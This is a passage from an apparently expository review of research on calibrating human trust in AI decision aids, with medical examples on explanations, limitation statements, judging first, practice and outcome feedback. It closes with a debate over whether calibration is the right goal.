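Older experiments in the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues had mixed results too. In several, showing confidence levels or reliability updates improved calibration. In some, such displays increased workload, and in one, people trusted unreliable uncertainty cues too much. A display that appears only when needed may have fewer drawbacks. Okamura and Yamada showed people a cue only when they relied on a system that was likely to be wrong or ignored one that was likely to be right. They did better than people who saw the system's performance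 all the time.

### Explaining the advice

An explanation gives people reasons they can check, and checking them helped several of the Danish psychologists notice an answer they had overlooked. But an explanation can also persuade people without helping them tell good advice from bad.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received advice from an AI, with or without an explanation in ordinary language. The AI gave either one combined recommendation or separate advice for each type of data. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and by 3.8 points with separate advice. But when the AI was wrong, participants overruled it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, the gain is not evidence that explanations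 helped people recognise wrong advice. Anything that makes people follow an AI more will improve their results if the AI is usually right when they disagree with it.

The two measures of reliance can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that listed the features that had influenced the AI, explanations that showed similar examples, and no explanation. Compared with feature lists, examples helped people accept good advice, raising relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% (99% confidence interval). Compared with no explanation, examples made people worse at rejecting bad advice, lowering relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% (95% confidence interval). Both intervals are wide, so the effects could be large or close to zero.

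People might do better to look at the evidence behind an explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on it less. Perhaps the evidence made them more critical, or perhaps people who already doubted the AI looked for evidence.

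*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a person's trust is low. The idea is that someone inclined to reject good advice will read the explanation more critically and has more to gain from it. This requires a fairly good estimate of the person's trust at that moment, which is hard to obtain.

Explanations also take time to read, and too much information can hinder people. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see more of how a model worked were worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes.

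### Stating what the system can't do

A hospital could tell its doctors about a program's weaknesses before they use it. An experiment by Khastgir and colleagues, also in the survey, supports this. Telling people what an automated vehicle could and couldn't do increased their trust in both a more capable and a less capable vehicle, yet they had fewer accidents with the less capable one. People who know when a vehicle is likely to fail can take over when they need to and trust it more the rest of the time, so higher trust can be appropriate even for a less capable vehicle.

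Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested several ways of introducing a medical AI to the public. Their 418 participants in the UK each looked at 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the areas that influenced it. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and its trustworthiness, and estimated how accurate it was.

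Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions. Other groups saw two examples in which the AI was confident, two in which it was not, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image of a lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction.

The examples made no clear difference to how well trust matched the AI's performance. The warning about distorted images did make a difference compared with seeing no examples, but only in the trust ratings of individual cases. Ventura and colleagues compared those ratings with six measures of the AI's performance, such as the share of correct predictions, and found a significant difference between the two groups for only three. The 30-item Trust in AI Scale showed no reliable effect after they adjusted for differences such as people's general tendency to trust AI.

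The set of 15 images that participants happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how far their case ratings were from the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed how good the predictions were. Some of the 31% may be arithmetic, however. If everyone gives a trust rating of 70 out of 100 whatever they see, those whose AI is right 70% of the time will look perfectly calibrated, and those whose AI is right 50% of the time will be 20 points off. The set of images explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, which suggests that participants noticed much less than the 31% would indicate.

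The participants barely distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy. Their ratings of the three had correlations between 0.87 and 0.93, so researchers may not get more precise answers by refining their questions.

Organisations may hesitate to state limitations because they fear losing trust. Recchia, Moser and Freeman (2024), in *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, tested whether stating them reduces trust in a pilot and two randomized experiments with 4,724 people in total. Participants imagined that they had kidney cancer and had to choose between monitoring it and having part of the kidney removed. They then saw an online tool that predicted the outcomes of both options.

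In the first experiment, the researchers analysed answers from 1,777 people in the UK. Some saw no statement about uncertainty. Others read that the true benefits to them might be higher or lower, or that the tool's estimates were "less well tested for people with the characteristics you have selected". The page also showed either no logo or the logo of the University of Cambridge, the National Health Service or the drug company GlaxoSmithKline.

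The statements had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the tool, and explained about 0.1% or less of the differences in their trust. The logos had a small effect, with a clear difference only between Cambridge and GlaxoSmithKline. People's general trust in doctors, scientists and health institutions mattered far more. Including it raised the explained share of differences in perceived trustworthiness from 0.3% to 9.1%.

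This result is good evidence that a brief, honest statement won't make people trust an organisation much less, because the experiment was large enough to detect even a small effect. It is less encouraging for calibration, since learning that a tool is less well tested for people like you is a reason to trust it less, but on average the participants did not. They may have overlooked the sentence or not known what to do with it. They also saw the page only once and had no real illness, and those who found the scenario less believable trusted the tool less.

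### Judging before seeing the advice

If a doctor records her own answer before she sees the program's, she can't mistake its suggestion for her own first impression, and she will notice when the two disagree. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. Ventura and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance even when people had explanations. Schaffernak and colleagues found that patients may also trust a doctor more if she assesses them before looking at a diagnostic program.

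People may defend an answer once they have given it. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a study of how students use ChatGPT, cites research in which people with more confidence in their first decision were more likely to keep it, particularly when that decision was right. Keeping a first answer is harmful when the confidence behind it is unjustified.

In the 100-patient example, suppose that judging first makes the doctor more independent. She was initially right and the program wrong about ten patients, and she now keeps her answer for seven of them instead of four. This raises her relative self-reliance from 40% to 70%. The program was right and she was initially wrong about 20 patients, and she now switches to its answer for 12 of them instead of 15. This lowers her relative AI reliance from 75% to 60%. She gains three correct answers and loses three, so she is still right about 84 patients.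 A researcher who measured only overreliance would report an improvement, even though the doctor's accuracy had not changed.

Judging first also takes time for every patient, including the 70 where she and the program agree. At two extra minutes each, 100 patients would add more than three hours to her work. A hospital might therefore require judging first only for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

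### Practice with failures

Practice with a system can teach people where it goes wrong. A doctor who has seen a sepsis detection program miss sepsis in several transplant patients is more likely to be careful with the next transplant patient than a doctor who has only read that the program is 95% accurate.

Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Johnson and colleagues in which people worked with another person and an automated teammate to photograph targets on the ground. A training phase helped them calibrate their trust. In *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023) studied how learning affects reliance. According to *Do Students Rely on AI?*, their experiment with 100 participants showed that learning was an important step towards appropriate reliance.

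A few examples may not be enough to correct miscalibrated trust. Ventura and colleagues' participants did no better after seeing two uncertain predictions than after seeing two confident ones, though those examples showed the AI's uncertainty rather than its errors. Twenty hours of AI training also did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from a chatbot's errors.

Practice could also make the doctor trust the program too little if half of the practice cases are failures but the program is wrong about only 5% of real patients. People are slow to regain trust in a system that performed badly at first. She would also need to know the real error rate. The hospital would have to prepare new cases after each update, because the program might no longer fail where it used to.

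### Feedback on outcomes

Feedback lets people correct their trust as they work. The listeners in Cheung and colleagues' experiment knew at once whether they liked a song, and within ten songs they gave the three systems different trust ratings. Ventura and colleagues' participants did not become better calibrated over 15 images. A likely reason is that nobody told them which lesions were melanomas.

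However, feedback doesn't always improve calibration. Several experiments in the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues found that it did, but Lu and Sarter found no effect from feedback about either the person's performance or the system's. Another experiment found that feedback was redundant when the system performed well.

A doctor may need feedback on many patients before she can judge how accurate the program is. If it was right about 18 of 20 patients, that is what she would expect from a program that is right 90% of the time, but one that is right 80% of the time would do at least as well in about 21% of such samples. A hospital can learn faster by combining the results of all its doctors, but staff then have to follow up the patients, including those who went home without being flagged. If the hospital reports outcomes only for patients with an alert, its doctors will learn about false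 alarms but not about missed cases.

### Whether calibration is the right goal

All these remedies are based on the assumption that trust should match capability. Wischnewski and colleagues agree, and advise researchers to seek calibrated trust rather than more trust. But they also conclude that trust and capability lie on different scales that can't be observed directly, so the two can't be compared directly. They add that the usual measures often can't show whether people trust a system too much or too little, and that the field needs better ones.

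Benk and Sokol argue that the focus on trust is part of the problem. They distinguish three levels of a decision: choosing between options, choosing a strategy for making that choice, and working out what the goals and options are. Following an AI is one strategy, which they class as delegating. A person could also apply a rule, follow a routine or proceed in small steps. Researchers who study calibration ask whether the AI deserves to have the decision delegated to it, and usually take everything else as settled.

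Suppose an AI system recommends intensive care for an 88-year-old woman with sepsis because it gives her the best chance of survival. Even if the prediction is right, she might care more about going home, or want to try antibiotics on the ward for a day before deciding. A study that counted how often her doctor followed correct predictions would not measure whether the decision suited her preferences. Talking with the AI might also change what she wants, and with it the standard for judging the AI's advice. Benk and Sokol therefore want AI systems to explore goals, options and uncertainties with people instead of just giving them a recommendation to accept or reject.

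One reply is that researchers should define calibration more rigorously rather than abandon it. Ziyang Guo and colleagues propose measuring reliance with statistical decision theory, by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who knows the value of each outcome and updates beliefs correctly. Jessica Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers who don't specify a decision problem in this way can't rigorously claim that participants decided badly. Benk and Sokol answer that such a framework works only when the problem is already defined, which excludes the decisions that concern them most.

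People still need calibrated trust in an AI system that helps them frame a decision. If the system suggests three options for an 88-year-old patient, her doctor has to judge whether it has left out a fourth. If it says that most patients of her age recover from intensive care, the doctor has to decide whether to believe that claim, which someone can check against hospital records. Without some idea of how much trust the system deserves, the doctor can't tell whether it is helping the patient clarify her wishes or steering her towards a poor choice.

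Benk and Sokol accept that trust matters but object to using calibration as the standard for every decision. They admit that judging a decision by how it was made is difficult, because people find it absurd to call a choice successful when it ended in injury. They offer a rough hierarchy of decisions but no measure of a good process to replace the measures they criticise. For the sepsis score, a hospital can follow up 100 patients and count how often its doctors were right to rely on it. The same kind of follow-up could show whether the program correctly predicted the 88-year-old's survival, but not whether she should have gone to intensive care.
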